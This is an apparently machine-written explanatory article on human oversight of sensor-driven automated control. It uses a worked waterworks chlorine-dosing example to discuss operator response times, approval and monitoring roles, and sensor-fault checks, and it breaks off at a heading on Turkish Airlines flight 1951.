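# Human oversight of automated decisions in sensor-driven cyber-physical systems

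## How sensors, models and actuators moved people from inputs to outputs

A cyber-physical system joins computers, networks and physical equipment so that software can sense and change the physical world. Examples include water treatment plants, power grids, insulin pumps and cars with automatic brakes. In industry, the hardware and software that monitor and control equipment are usually called operational technology. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines it broadly as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment and detect or cause a direct change in it.

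Human oversight of a sensor-driven cyber-physical system means supervising what the software does and correcting it when it goes wrong. When a person reads a gauge and then turns a valve, there is little to supervise, because the same person judges the data and takes the action. In many plants, vehicles and devices, however, sensors now feed a model whose output moves the equipment directly, and nobody reads the data first. People who used to gather and judge the inputs now watch the outputs, meaning what the machinery does, and have to notice from the outside when it is wrong.

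### The control loop

The basic unit of all such systems is the control loop, a repeating cycle of measurement and adjustment. NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop* lists its parts. Sensors turn a physical quantity, such as pressure or distance, into data. A controller interprets the data and works out commands from its set points, the values the process should hold. Actuators, such as valves, switches and motors, turn the commands into physical changes. Disturbances then alter the process, the sensors produce new signals, and the cycle repeats.

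An invented waterworks makes this concrete. It treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour (m³/h) and adds chlorine to kill microbes. The usual dose is 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The water consumes 1.0 mg/L of that, because chlorine reacts with the impurities in it, and the remaining 0.5 mg/L, the residual, is the plant's target. The plant's upper limit for the residual is 2 mg/L. After dosing, the water passes through a 500 m³ tank, which at this flow delays supply by 30 minutes. Once a minute the loop runs through seven steps:

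1. *Environment.* Water arrives, more or less dirty, and mixes with chlorine from the dosing pump.
2. *Sensor reading.* Sensors measure the flow, the turbidity (cloudiness) and the chlorine just after mixing.
3. *Transmission and processing.* The readings travel over the plant's network, and software converts them into usable units and smooths out noise.
4. *Model output.* From the three readings the model estimates whether the present dose is too low or too high to give a residual of 0.5 mg/L.
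5. *Decision rule.* A rule turns the estimate into a choice. If the dose looks too low, it should go up by 0.1 mg/L.
6. *Command.* The controller sends the new setting to the dosing pump, which is the actuator.
7. *Changed environment.* A different amount of chlorine enters the water, and the next minute's readings should reflect it.

The loop can correct its own small errors only if the effect of each action comes back as a reading, which the last step does not guarantee. If the dose was slightly too high, the next chlorine reading is also high, and the loop lowers the dose.

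Plants ran loops like this long before they used learned models. With a fixed rule, an engineer specifies how the system responds to a reading, such as raising the dose if the residual is below 0.5 mg/L. Anyone can read the rule and work out what it will do for any reading. A learned model instead derives the relation between readings and actions from past records, in this case the plant's history of flow, turbidity, chlorine and dose. It can use combinations of readings for which nobody wrote a rule, and might raise the dose as turbidity climbs, before the residual falls. However, the relation is stored in a large set of fitted numbers, which are harder to interpret than a written rule, and it holds only for conditions resembling those in the records.

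*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries, accepts that AI can make critical infrastructure more efficient and improve decisions. The risks it lists include process models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes. A new source of raw water could cause drift at the waterworks, because the right dose for a given turbidity would change while the model stayed the same. A fixed rule also goes out of date, but an engineer can reread it and see why. The learned model is not to blame for every problem that follows, since a false chlorine reading would distort the output of the one-line rule just as badly.

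### The same task with and without its human

There are at least three ways to dose this water. In manual dosing, an operator reads the chlorine gauge, decides on a dose and turns a valve. In advised dosing, the operator types the gauge reading into a program, the program recommends a dose, and the operator sets the pump. In automatic dosing, sensors send readings to a model, and the model's output sets the pump.

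*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that a machine can take over into four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This framework, from human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines), shows which functions each arrangement takes over from people.

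| Stage | Manual dosing | Advised dosing | Automatic dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Operator reads the gauge | Operator reads the gauge and types in the value | Sensors |
| Analysing it | Operator | Program | Model |
| Choosing | Operator | Operator, on the program's advice | Decision rule |
| Acting | Operator turns the valve | Operator sets the pump | Controller and pump |

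On paper, advised dosing removes the human only from analysis. The human's part in the first row is easy to overlook. An operator who types in a chlorine value of 0.2 mg/L has read the gauge herself. She may remember that it showed 0.5 an hour ago and that nothing about the water has changed since, or that a colleague had the sensor out for cleaning that morning. Nobody designed data entry as a safety check, but it worked as one because a person could hardly copy down a number without forming some opinion of it. Automatic dosing removes the human from all four rows, which also removes this check.

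The table omits monitoring, which is now the operator's job. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and that it can put new coordination demands on the operator. *Task partitioning* means dividing work between person and machine. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for what the system does.

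Each of the four stages can also be automated to a different degree. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review of farm robots, applies a ten-point scale to choosing and acting, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the robot decides and acts autonomously. At level 4, the robot proposes an action and the human remains free to choose another. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the action before the robot goes ahead. A waterworks could therefore automate its sensing completely and still leave the choice of dose at level 4. The operator would then approve every change based on a measurement she had not taken herself.

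Researchers still use the four-stage framework to sort tasks. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of software that helps clinicians check which drugs a patient really takes, maps gathering drug data, finding discrepancies and resolving them onto the first three stages. The framework has a poorer record of predicting how well operators will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that human-factors models have shown little utility for that purpose. Because their evidence comes from process control, it applies directly to plants like the waterworks. The four stages are therefore a sound way to describe which work people no longer do, but tests with operators are needed to find out how well people will do the work that remains.

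### Why people stopped gathering the data

There was a good case for taking people out of the first stage. Kevin Ashton, a co-founder of the Auto-ID Center, thinks he was probably the first to say "Internet of Things", in a 1999 presentation about radio tags in Procter & Gamble's supply chain. He explained the phrase in RFID Journal's *That ‘Internet of Things’ Thing* (2009). Computers, he wrote, depended almost wholly on people for information. People had captured nearly all of the roughly 50 petabytes of data on the internet by typing, pressing a record button, taking a picture or scanning a bar code. In an interview for Smithsonian magazine's *Kevin Ashton Describes “the Internet of Things”*, he called twentieth-century computers "brains without senses". His 2009 article argued that people are not very good at recording facts about things in the real world because they have "limited time,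 attention and accuracy". If computers gathered the data themselves, we could track and count everything, cut waste and loss, and know when things needed repair or replacement.

This is hard to dispute for the waterworks, since no operator will read three gauges every minute, day and night, and copy the figures without a mistake. But Ashton's argument is about capturing data, and it doesn't justify using that data to control a pump automatically.

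Perrone, Vecchio and colleagues (2019) write in *The Internet of things* that the original promise of the Internet of Things was to make everyday objects autonomous as well as connected. This requires "closing the loop", by which they mean sensing, communicating, reasoning, making decisions and acting back on the physical world. They trace the idea to a model of self-managing computer systems that Horn proposed in 2001, in which software monitors, analyses, plans and executes using a store of knowledge. Horn wanted users to concentrate on what they wished to accomplish and let the system run itself.

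A large system of sensors and closed control loops resembles a robot, which is classically defined as a machine that senses, thinks and acts. Security writers have pointed out that a network can do the same with cameras and thermostats as its sensors, remote computers to process the data, and drones and cars to act, although these parts are far apart. Because the parts are so spread out, there is no obvious place from which a person can oversee the whole system. A technician beside the dosing pump can see the pump, another beside the mixing chamber can see the sensor, and the model may run in a building that neither has entered.

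Ashton's premise was that limited time and attention made people poor at entering data. The same limits are likely to make them poor at watching a screen on which nothing goes wrong most days.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators say a human is *in the loop* if an action waits for a person's approval, *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene while the system is acting. At the waterworks, a human in the loop would have to approve up to 60 dose changes an hour, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. A human on the loop would have a display and a stop button, which help only if there is time to use them. At night, with the site empty and no remote connection, the human would be out of the loop.

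Other writers use the same words differently, so a reader who moves between documents has to check what they mean. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the terms through old technical reports. Anderson and Fort found "human in the loop" in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, part of a line of work on missile fire control that treated the human as a component. Birmingham and Taylor had argued in 1954 that a control system performs best when the behaviour it demands of the man is as simple as possible, ideally "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". The early literature also describes the human as a safety monitor, but as a secondary meaning. "Out of the loop" was already a catchphrase in 1963, according to Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme. The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found, from 2000, concerned touch-feedback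 devices, not monitoring.

The disagreement affects who counts as being in the loop. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI defined a human in the loop as one who can intervene in every decision cycle. An operator with a stop button meets that definition, even though no dose waits for her approval. Merat and colleagues, writing about automated vehicles in 2018, counted a driver as out of the loop if he was not monitoring the driving situation, even with his hands on the wheel. Their definition describes what the person is doing, whereas the three definitions above describe what the arrangement permits, so a plant can meet the definition of "on the loop" even when its operator is asleep.

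Anderson and Fort object to the whole vocabulary because it leaves unclear whether the human is part of the machine or its overseer. The objection is persuasive for approvals. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, in a system that its builders never designed to respect her judgement. They write that this gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that a human in the loop can exercise effective control, but only if the system is intentionally designed for it and there is an argument that the particular system achieves it.

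### Oversight and control

The same paper distinguishes control from oversight, two terms that laws and standards tend to use interchangeably. For Manheim and Homewood, control is part of running the system. It happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of management and policy, and works through detection, repair and incentives to do better. They call the two together "supervision".

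A hard limit on the dosing pump and an operator's hand on the stop button are both forms of control, while a review of last week's dosing records is oversight. Some cases, such as an alarm that flags odd readings, fall between the two. Nobody watches continuously, but a person can step in once the alarm sounds. The paper treats this as oversight, and adds that oversight can prevent a failure only if it can trigger some means of control. If there were no way to stop the pump, an alarm at the waterworks could alert staff to an overdose but not help them prevent it.

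Whether a person oversees a system or is part of its control also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The paper's example is a production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system from outside if it consists of the line alone, but she is a human in the loop and part of its control if it includes her. Management has to choose, and Manheim and Homewood ask above all that it state which method it relies on and how that method is supposed to work.

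Some systems can suitably be controlled without any human. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set strict limits in advance. That works because they can formalise the relevant equipment and every scenario in which the limits must apply. Control theory from the 1960s and 1970s, which the paper draws on, adds that controlling a system requires knowing the system and getting sufficient feedback from it. Where the limits are incomplete or conditions change, the system needs some continuing human supervision.

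According to the paper, the essential requirement for all forms of oversight is the ability to detect failures. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, have set dose ranges and flow rates, and people monitor them, but miscommunication or alert fatigue can still lead to failures. Whether a person overseeing outputs can detect a failure depends on the evidence they receive.

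### A plausible command from a false reading

Suppose that the waterworks' chlorine sensor sticks at 0.2 mg/L when the water is fine, with a true residual of 0.5 mg/L. The model receives a value well below target, so the dose goes up by 0.1 mg/L. A minute later the reading is still 0.2, so the dose goes up again. The table shows how the fault develops, assuming that nobody intervenes, the pump can keep up, and water leaves the tank in the order it entered, without losing more chlorine there.

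| Minutes after the fault | Dose (mg/L) | Sensor reading (mg/L) | True residual after mixing (mg/L) | Residual leaving the tank (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 45 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

On another day, nothing is broken, but dirtier water consumes 1.3 mg/L of chlorine instead of 1.0. The residual falls to 0.2 mg/L, which the sensor reads correctly. The dose rises to 1.6, 1.7 and then 1.8 mg/L, and stops there because the residual is back at 0.5. For three minutes, the commands are identical to those on the day with the fault. An operator who watches only the pump cannot tell a fault from normal operation, however alert she is, because each command is the correct response to the sensor reading.

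The readings differ from the first minute. On the day of dirty water, the chlorine value rises with the dose, to 0.3, then 0.4, then 0.5, while on the day of the fault it stays the same. Comparing the dose with the reading shows that something is broken, but a person who sees only the output cannot make that comparison.

Manheim and Homewood distinguish two reasons why human review misses mistakes. One is that reviewers are fallible, which further review can make up for. The other is that they lack the understanding needed to catch a given type of failure, in which case further review does not help. A second operator watching the same pump display would lack that understanding too, so adding one would not help.

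She could instead check the physical effect by testing the water. This is a better check because it does not depend on the faulty sensor, but its value depends on where she takes the sample. If she tested the water by hand just after mixing, at minute 3, she would find 0.8 mg/L against a sensor reading of 0.2 and discover the fault. If she tested it at the tank outlet at minute 30, she would find the target of 0.5 mg/L, even though the water entering the tank had seven times that residual. The outlet reaches the plant's limit only at minute 45. By then all 500 m³ in the tank are at or above 2 mg/L, and stopping the pump does not lower that concentration. The waterworks also cannot take back water that people have already drunk, whereas a bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer.

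Checks on outputs eventually catch this fault. A dose of 3.0 mg/L is twice the usual one, and an experienced operator would probably question it well before minute 15. But these checks work only once a command looks unusual, and a false reading can do harm while the commands still look normal. Checks on inputs can also miss errors. If the model has drifted, the dose can be wrong even when every reading is true, and the error then shows only in the dose or in the water.

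## Deciding which actions a person must approve or watch

No plant has enough staff to check every input and output of its software, so designers must decide how a person oversees each action. The person can approve it beforehand, watch the system carry it out, or set limits in advance and review the records afterwards.

### Choosing a role for each action

The designers begin by listing every action the model can cause. The list should include series of actions as well as single ones, because one increase of 0.1 mg/L in the waterworks' chlorine dose hardly matters, but thirty such increases in a row add up to an overdose. It should also include changes in both directions. A chlorine sensor that sticks at too high a reading makes the model cut the dose, and if the model cuts it by 0.1 mg/L a minute, the dose falls to 1.0 mg/L after five minutes. The water consumes all of that chlorine, leaving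 no residual to protect it against microbes.

They then rate each entry by its worst harm, by whether anyone can reverse it, and by the time until the harm occurs.

| Action | Worst harm | Reversible? | Time until harm | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change of 0.1 mg/L | Residual slightly off target | Yes, a minute later | None from one change | Limits in advance, later review |
| Repeated increases | Water above the limit of 2 mg/L | Only until it leaves the tank | 15 minutes at the pump, 45 in the supply | Limit at the pump, live monitoring for the supply |
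| Repeated cuts | Water with no residual | Only until it leaves the tank | 5 minutes at the pump, 35 in the supply | Limit at the pump, live monitoring for the supply |
| Resuming automatic dosing after a fault | The fault returns | As for increases and cuts | 35 minutes or more | Prior approval, with manual dosing meanwhile |

Prior approval suits actions that could do severe or permanent harm, if they are rare and waiting is safe. Live monitoring suits actions that a person has time to notice and correct. Limits with later review suit actions that are trivial, or too fast or too frequent for a person to approve or watch. Engineers should not automate an action if it can do permanent harm faster than anyone can react and they cannot say in advance which commands are dangerous, because none of these methods fits it.

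Approving every dose at the waterworks is impractical. The loop makes 1,440 decisions a day, and approving them at 30 seconds each would take 12 hours, or half of every shift. These approvals would also achieve little, since an operator who needs 15 minutes to deal with a fault is unlikely to find one in 30 seconds.

### The time condition

Live monitoring can prevent a harm only if

*detection + noticing + diagnosis + action < time from fault to harm.*

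Detection lasts from the fault until an instrument raises an alarm, and noticing lasts until a person is aware of it. During diagnosis, that person works out what is wrong and what to do. Action ends when the physical process responds, which may be some time after the person presses the button.

The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects a similar calculation. Its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) says that a plant that relies on its operators must show that they have time to detect and diagnose a fault, then plan and complete their response. Engineers find the time available by modelling the fault, and the time required by analysing the task, simulating it or observing people do it.

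In the case of the waterworks' stuck chlorine sensor, suppose an alarm sounds at minute 10, when the dose reaches 2.5 mg/L, and the operator needs 15 minutes to notice it, find the cause and act. She acts at minute 25, ten minutes after the residual at the pump reached the limit, so she is too late to prevent overdosing. However, the overdosed water doesn't start to leave the tank until minute 45. If the plant has a valve for diverting the tank's outflow to waste, she has 20 minutes to use it. Resetting the pump isn't enough, because about 167 m³ of overdosed water has already entered the tank.

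An earlier alarm would not help the operator meet the deadline at the pump. On the day of dirty water, the dose rose to 1.8 mg/L for good reason, so an alarm set much below 1.9 would sound needlessly on such days. The dose reaches 1.9 at minute 4 and she acts at minute 19, still four minutes late. Preventing the overdose requires a control that works without her, such as a ceiling on the dose.

Another option is to make the system wait for approval. If every dose above 2.5 mg/L needed approval, the residual would stay at 1.5 mg/L while the operator investigated, and she would receive a request only when something unusual was happening. But waiting has to be safe too. If the water were so dirty that it needed 3.0 mg/L, holding the dose at 2.5 mg/L would leave no residual.

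The calculation also assumes that the alarm works during the fault. An alarm on a high chlorine reading would never sound here, because the sensor is stuck at 0.2 mg/L, but an alarm on the dose does. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, counts a human response as a layer of protection only if no single failure can disable two layers. He applies this rule to people as well. If an operator's mistake started the trouble, the plant should not count on the same operator to correct it, since the fatigue or distraction behind the mistake may still be there.

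### How quickly drivers take over

Experiments on automated driving show how much human response time varies. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. In each study, the car drove itself until it issued a takeover request or something happened on the road, and researchers measured how long the driver then took to brake, steer or press a button.

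The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each experimental condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range from 0.69 to 19.79. At 100 km/h a car covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation describes differences between the averages, so it leaves out most of the variation between individual drivers.

Individual experiments show that variation better. The first and last rows of the table come from experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite. The other rows come from *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles.

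| Situation | Mean (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at a conspicuous red stop sign | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Younger drivers, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Younger drivers, no other task, dense traffic | 3.52 | 1.17 |
| Younger drivers who were reading | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Older drivers who were reading | 4.33 | 1.84 |
| Drivers given a 60-second countdown | 19.8 | 9.3 |

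The drivers in the countdown result may have been able to react faster. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, drivers with a larger time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. People who have time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, and this delay is harder to avoid because the driver has to put the device down. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over. Since most of the experiments tested each person repeatedly, their averages probably underestimate how long a driver would need for her first takeover after months of uneventful driving.

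Warnings clearly help drivers take over faster, but how much faster is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over an average of 0.58 seconds faster with a take-over request than without one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that alerts cut take-over time by 64.7 per cent.

Average takeover times are least informative about the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Takeover times are right-skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. Eriksson and Stanton reported times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. The published means also leave out people who never responded, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict the takeover time for the driver and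 situation and add a buffer. They also argue against giving drivers as much time as possible, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

Results from real cars can differ substantially from simulator results. Liang and colleagues cite data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found.

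Danger can continue after a driver takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars had driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds) was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A designer who measures only until the driver first touches the pedal will therefore underestimate the time needed.

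None of these figures can replace the waterworks operator's 15 minutes. A driver is at the controls, can see the hazard, and has to make a movement she has made thousands of times. The operator may be in another room and must first work out whether the problem is in the sensor, the model or the water.

### What process-safety practice assumes about operators

When engineers in the chemical and nuclear industries calculate risk, they have to estimate how often an operator will fail. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, gives a typical figure of one failure for every ten times an operator in a well-designed system needs to act. The lowest rate it accepts is one in a hundred, and only where exceptional care has gone into alarms, instructions and training. If a stuck sensor triggered the waterworks' dose alarm once a year, the operator failed one time in ten, and nothing else protected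 the supply, customers would receive overdosed water about once a decade.

Companies make different planning assumptions about how much an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) describes some firms that give the response no credit and others that assume it cuts risk by a factor of 100. The second assumption brings obligations because, under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a company credits with cutting risk more than tenfold counts as a safety instrumented system, with the operator as one of its parts. Bridges, who runs a process-safety consultancy, wants evidence from the site itself. He recommends enough practice to bring the probability of failing to act in time below 0.1, which may mean drilling each operator on each alarm once a year.

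Such figures apply only if the operator has enough time, and the rules for how much is enough also vary. Bridges wants the operator to finish within half the time available, and wants that allowance to exceed 5 minutes for work entirely from the control room or 10 minutes for work that requires going into the plant. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a consultancy paper, gives a 90 per cent success rate for a trained operator who has clear indications, always monitors the process and has more than 20 minutes. ONR expects nuclear plants to manage without human intervention for about 30 minutes, and quotes an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that allows 60 minutes for actions outside the control room.

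The waterworks' alarm sounds at minute 10. The operator then has 5 minutes before the residual at the pump reaches the limit and 35 minutes before overdosed water enters the supply.

| Rule | Preventing overdosing at the pump (5 minutes) | Keeping it out of the supply (35 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges: half the time available | Fails, with 2.5 minutes allowed | Passes, with 17.5 minutes allowed |
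| exida: more than 20 minutes | Fails | Passes |
| ONR: about 30 minutes without a person | Fails | Passes if she can divert the water in the last 5 minutes |
| IAEA example: 60 minutes outside the control room | Fails | Fails |

Under all four rules, the operator cannot serve as the protection at the pump. The rules differ on the supply, where the answer may depend on whether she can work the diversion valve from her desk. The nuclear figures are probably too strict for a plant this simple. ONR attributes the 30 minutes to the difficulty of diagnosing faults in power reactors, and it allows operators of simpler facilities to justify a shorter time.

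### The case against the human on the loop

The time condition assumes that live supervision can work if there is enough time. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, Leins and Kaspersen (2021) doubt that it can work at all for complex systems, especially those that include AI. They contrast today's systems with the case of Stanislav Petrov of the Soviet Air Defence Forces. When alarms indicated an imminent nuclear attack in 1983, Petrov understood the limits of the machine's analysis and judged the alarms to be a malfunction. Leins and Kaspersen write that he had 30 minutes to decide, whereas today's automated systems make decisions in milliseconds.

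This comparison mixes two different quantities, the thirty minutes Petrov had to respond and the milliseconds a computer takes to calculate. The Soviet computers presumably also calculated faster than Petrov could think. The waterworks' model might compute a dose in a millisecond, but the operator has 35 minutes after the alarm before overdosed water reaches the supply, slightly more than Petrov had. The comparison is fair for a car about to hit something, because the harm follows within seconds.

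Their seven claims fare differently when applied to slow and fast processes.

They argue that speed, complexity and scale often leave no time to challenge a system. This is true of emergency braking, but not of the waterworks, at least while one operator watches one plant. If she watched fifty plants and several alarms sounded together, she could run out of time even though she still had half an hour to respond to each tank.

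They add that remote supervision is riskier because of network delays and missing information. A one-second delay matters to a remote driver, who may have only a few seconds to act, but not to an operator diverting a tank. Missing information is a problem however much time the operator has. A remote operator cannot take a water sample, and sending someone to do it could use up most of her 35 minutes.

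In a slow process, a person can interact meaningfully with data, sensors or actuators while they operate. Some claim that nobody can, because no single person can understand the whole system, but the task does not require that much understanding. The waterworks operator can discover the stuck sensor by testing the water just after mixing, and can then dose by hand, without knowing how the model weighs turbidity. She would need to understand more to recognise a subtle error in the model itself. In a fast process, nobody can inspect the data, sensors or actuators in time.

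Leins and Kaspersen are right that people cannot usefully intervene in running code in either kind of process. This matters little to an operator who can switch the model off. It matters more to the engineers who have to find out why the model failed, but they can do that afterwards.

A supervisor can become bored or lose her skills even when she has plenty of time. A slow, reliable process may make both problems worse because it gives her so little to do.

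The remaining claim is that "the human" is usually one of a narrow group of specialists, who may not represent the people affected and whose managers do not always listen to them. Petrov had the power to override the system, and Leins and Kaspersen ask whether someone today would have that power. Speed has no bearing on whether the specialists are representative, but their authority directly affects the time condition. If the waterworks operator needs her manager's permission to send water to waste, the time she needs to act includes the wait for an answer.

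The essay argues for its seven claims but gives no measurements to support them. *On the Loop* (Fagan, 2022) repeats most of them for manufacturing in nearly the same words but adds no evidence from factories.

One reply is that people can exercise authority before the system runs. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argued that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines. Where errors could be disastrous, designers commonly limit that authority by letting a person take over or by adding an automatic rule that blocks harmful actions. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft with no human in the loop, because signals from Earth would have arrived too late for urgent problems, but engineers still chose the software's tasks and the conditions under which it would operate. Similarly, the waterworks'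 staff can set a limit in advance on how much chlorine the pump may deliver, and that limit takes effect faster than any operator could act.

Leins and Kaspersen would probably accept much of this. They recommend asking whether automation is suitable at all and involving experts from several disciplines throughout a system's life. They object to relying on someone to watch the system once it has started. That objection is sound for fast processes, where the time condition leads to the same conclusion. It goes too far as a general rule, because it would also rule out relying on an operator who has 20 minutes left to divert a tank.

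Limits set in advance can be poorly judged or incomplete. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that designers may give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, or restrict a capable one so tightly that people end up doing its work, as happened at NASA when a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged the early Mars rovers. Limits protect only against dangers that somebody has foreseen. If engineers at a waterworks considered only overdosing, they might set a maximum chlorine dose but no minimum, and the pump could then stop adding chlorine without breaking any rule.

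## Checking sensor data that no person reads

An operator who types in a reading also informally checks whether it looks odd. When sensors feed a model directly, software has to do this check instead, so engineers must decide in advance what counts as an odd value. They can choose from several tests, but each lets some false readings through.

### What each test catches and misses

| Test | Catches | Misses | Who should get the result |
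|---|---|---|---|
| Range: is the value possible? | Broken wires, dead sensors | False values within the range | Maintenance staff |
| Rate of change: has the value jumped, or stopped moving? | Spikes, loose connections, frozen readings | Slow drift | Maintenance staff, or the operator if the fault persists |
| Calibration: does the sensor measure a known sample correctly? | Drift, constant offsets | Faults that begin afterwards | Maintenance staff |
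| Physical model: does the value fit the other measurements? | Plausible but false values | Errors too small to stand out from normal variation | Operator |
| Redundant sensors: do they agree? | The failure of one sensor | Failures that affect all of them | Maintenance staff if a vote settles it, otherwise the operator |
| Training data: has the model met such readings before? | Conditions new to the model | False readings that look familiar | Operator |

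Software can discard an impossible value because this requires no judgment. The operator should get a result when it has more than one possible explanation and she can find out which is right, for example by testing the water. If the plant can run safely on its other sensors, the result can go to maintenance staff. The operator should not get every result, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

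The waterworks' stuck chlorine sensor passes the range test because 0.2 mg/L is an ordinary value. The sudden fall from 0.5 to 0.2 mg/L could fail a rate-of-change test, but only if the limit were so strict that a real fall caused by dirtier water would fail too. A test for frozen readings would eventually catch the fault, since a working sensor's readings fluctuate slightly, but it needs several identical values in a row, and the chlorine dose rises in the meantime.

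Slow drift is harder to find because the control loop compensates for it. Suppose the sensor's reading drops another 0.01 mg/L below the true value each day. After 30 days the sensor reads 0.3 mg/L too low, but the display still shows 0.5 mg/L because the loop has raised the dose, and the true residual is 0.8 mg/L. Weekly calibration would keep the error to about 0.07 mg/L if the technician does it properly.

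All these tests are designed to catch accidental errors. Operators who are concerned about deliberately falsified readings must also protect the plant's sensors and network from tampering.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A physical model can catch the stuck sensor early. The residual should equal the dose minus the chlorine that the water consumes, normally 1.0 mg/L. The table compares this prediction with the stuck sensor's reading and lists what a second, healthy sensor would read under two explanations.

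| Minute | Dose (mg/L) | Predicted residual (mg/L) | Reading (mg/L) | Gap (mg/L) | Second sensor if the first is stuck (mg/L) | Second sensor if consumption is rising (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

An alarm set at a gap of 0.5 mg/L sounds at minute 2, eight minutes before the alarm on the dose. A limit of 0.3 mg/L would be too low, because on the day of dirty water consumption rose once to 1.3 mg/L and stayed there, which made the gap 0.3 mg/L although nothing was broken.

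The gap alone is not enough to tell a stuck sensor from a real increase in consumption. If consumption rose to 1.3, then 1.4, then 1.5 mg/L, a working sensor would give the same readings as the stuck one. The dose should stop rising if the sensor is stuck, but continue rising if consumption has increased. Turbidity offers a clue, but some impurities consume chlorine without clouding the water. If a second chlorine sensor reads 0.7 mg/L at minute 2, as predicted, the first sensor is wrong. If it also reads 0.2, consumption has probably risen.

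Even with this alarm, the operator would act at minute 17, two minutes too late to prevent overdosing at the pump. The software therefore has to automatically stop raising the dose when the readings conflict, while she finds out why.

### Voting and shared failures

With two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong without further evidence. With three, it can follow the two that agree. Suppose that each sensor has a probability of 0.01 of failing between inspections, that the failures are independent, and that any two failed sensors outvote the good one. The vote fails if exactly two sensors fail or all three do:

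*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.*

This is about 33 times better than one sensor. But suppose that 5 per cent of failures strike all three sensors at once. These shared failures alone contribute

*0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,*

which is more than the whole of the earlier figure. With the remaining independent failures, the total is about 0.0008, so the three sensors are only about 13 times better than one. Buying two more would hardly help. A three-out-of-five vote cuts the independent part to about 0.00001 but leaves the 0.0005 untouched.

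Sensors that share equipment or maintenance can fail together. Three chlorine sensors on one sample pipe all give wrong readings if the pipe blocks, or if a technician calibrates them with the same spoiled solution. The readings still agree with each other, so the vote does not detect the error. In these cases, a check that works in a different way, such as the physical prediction or a hand test, is more useful than another sensor of the same kind. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and a plant would have to estimate its own figure from its failure records.

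### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

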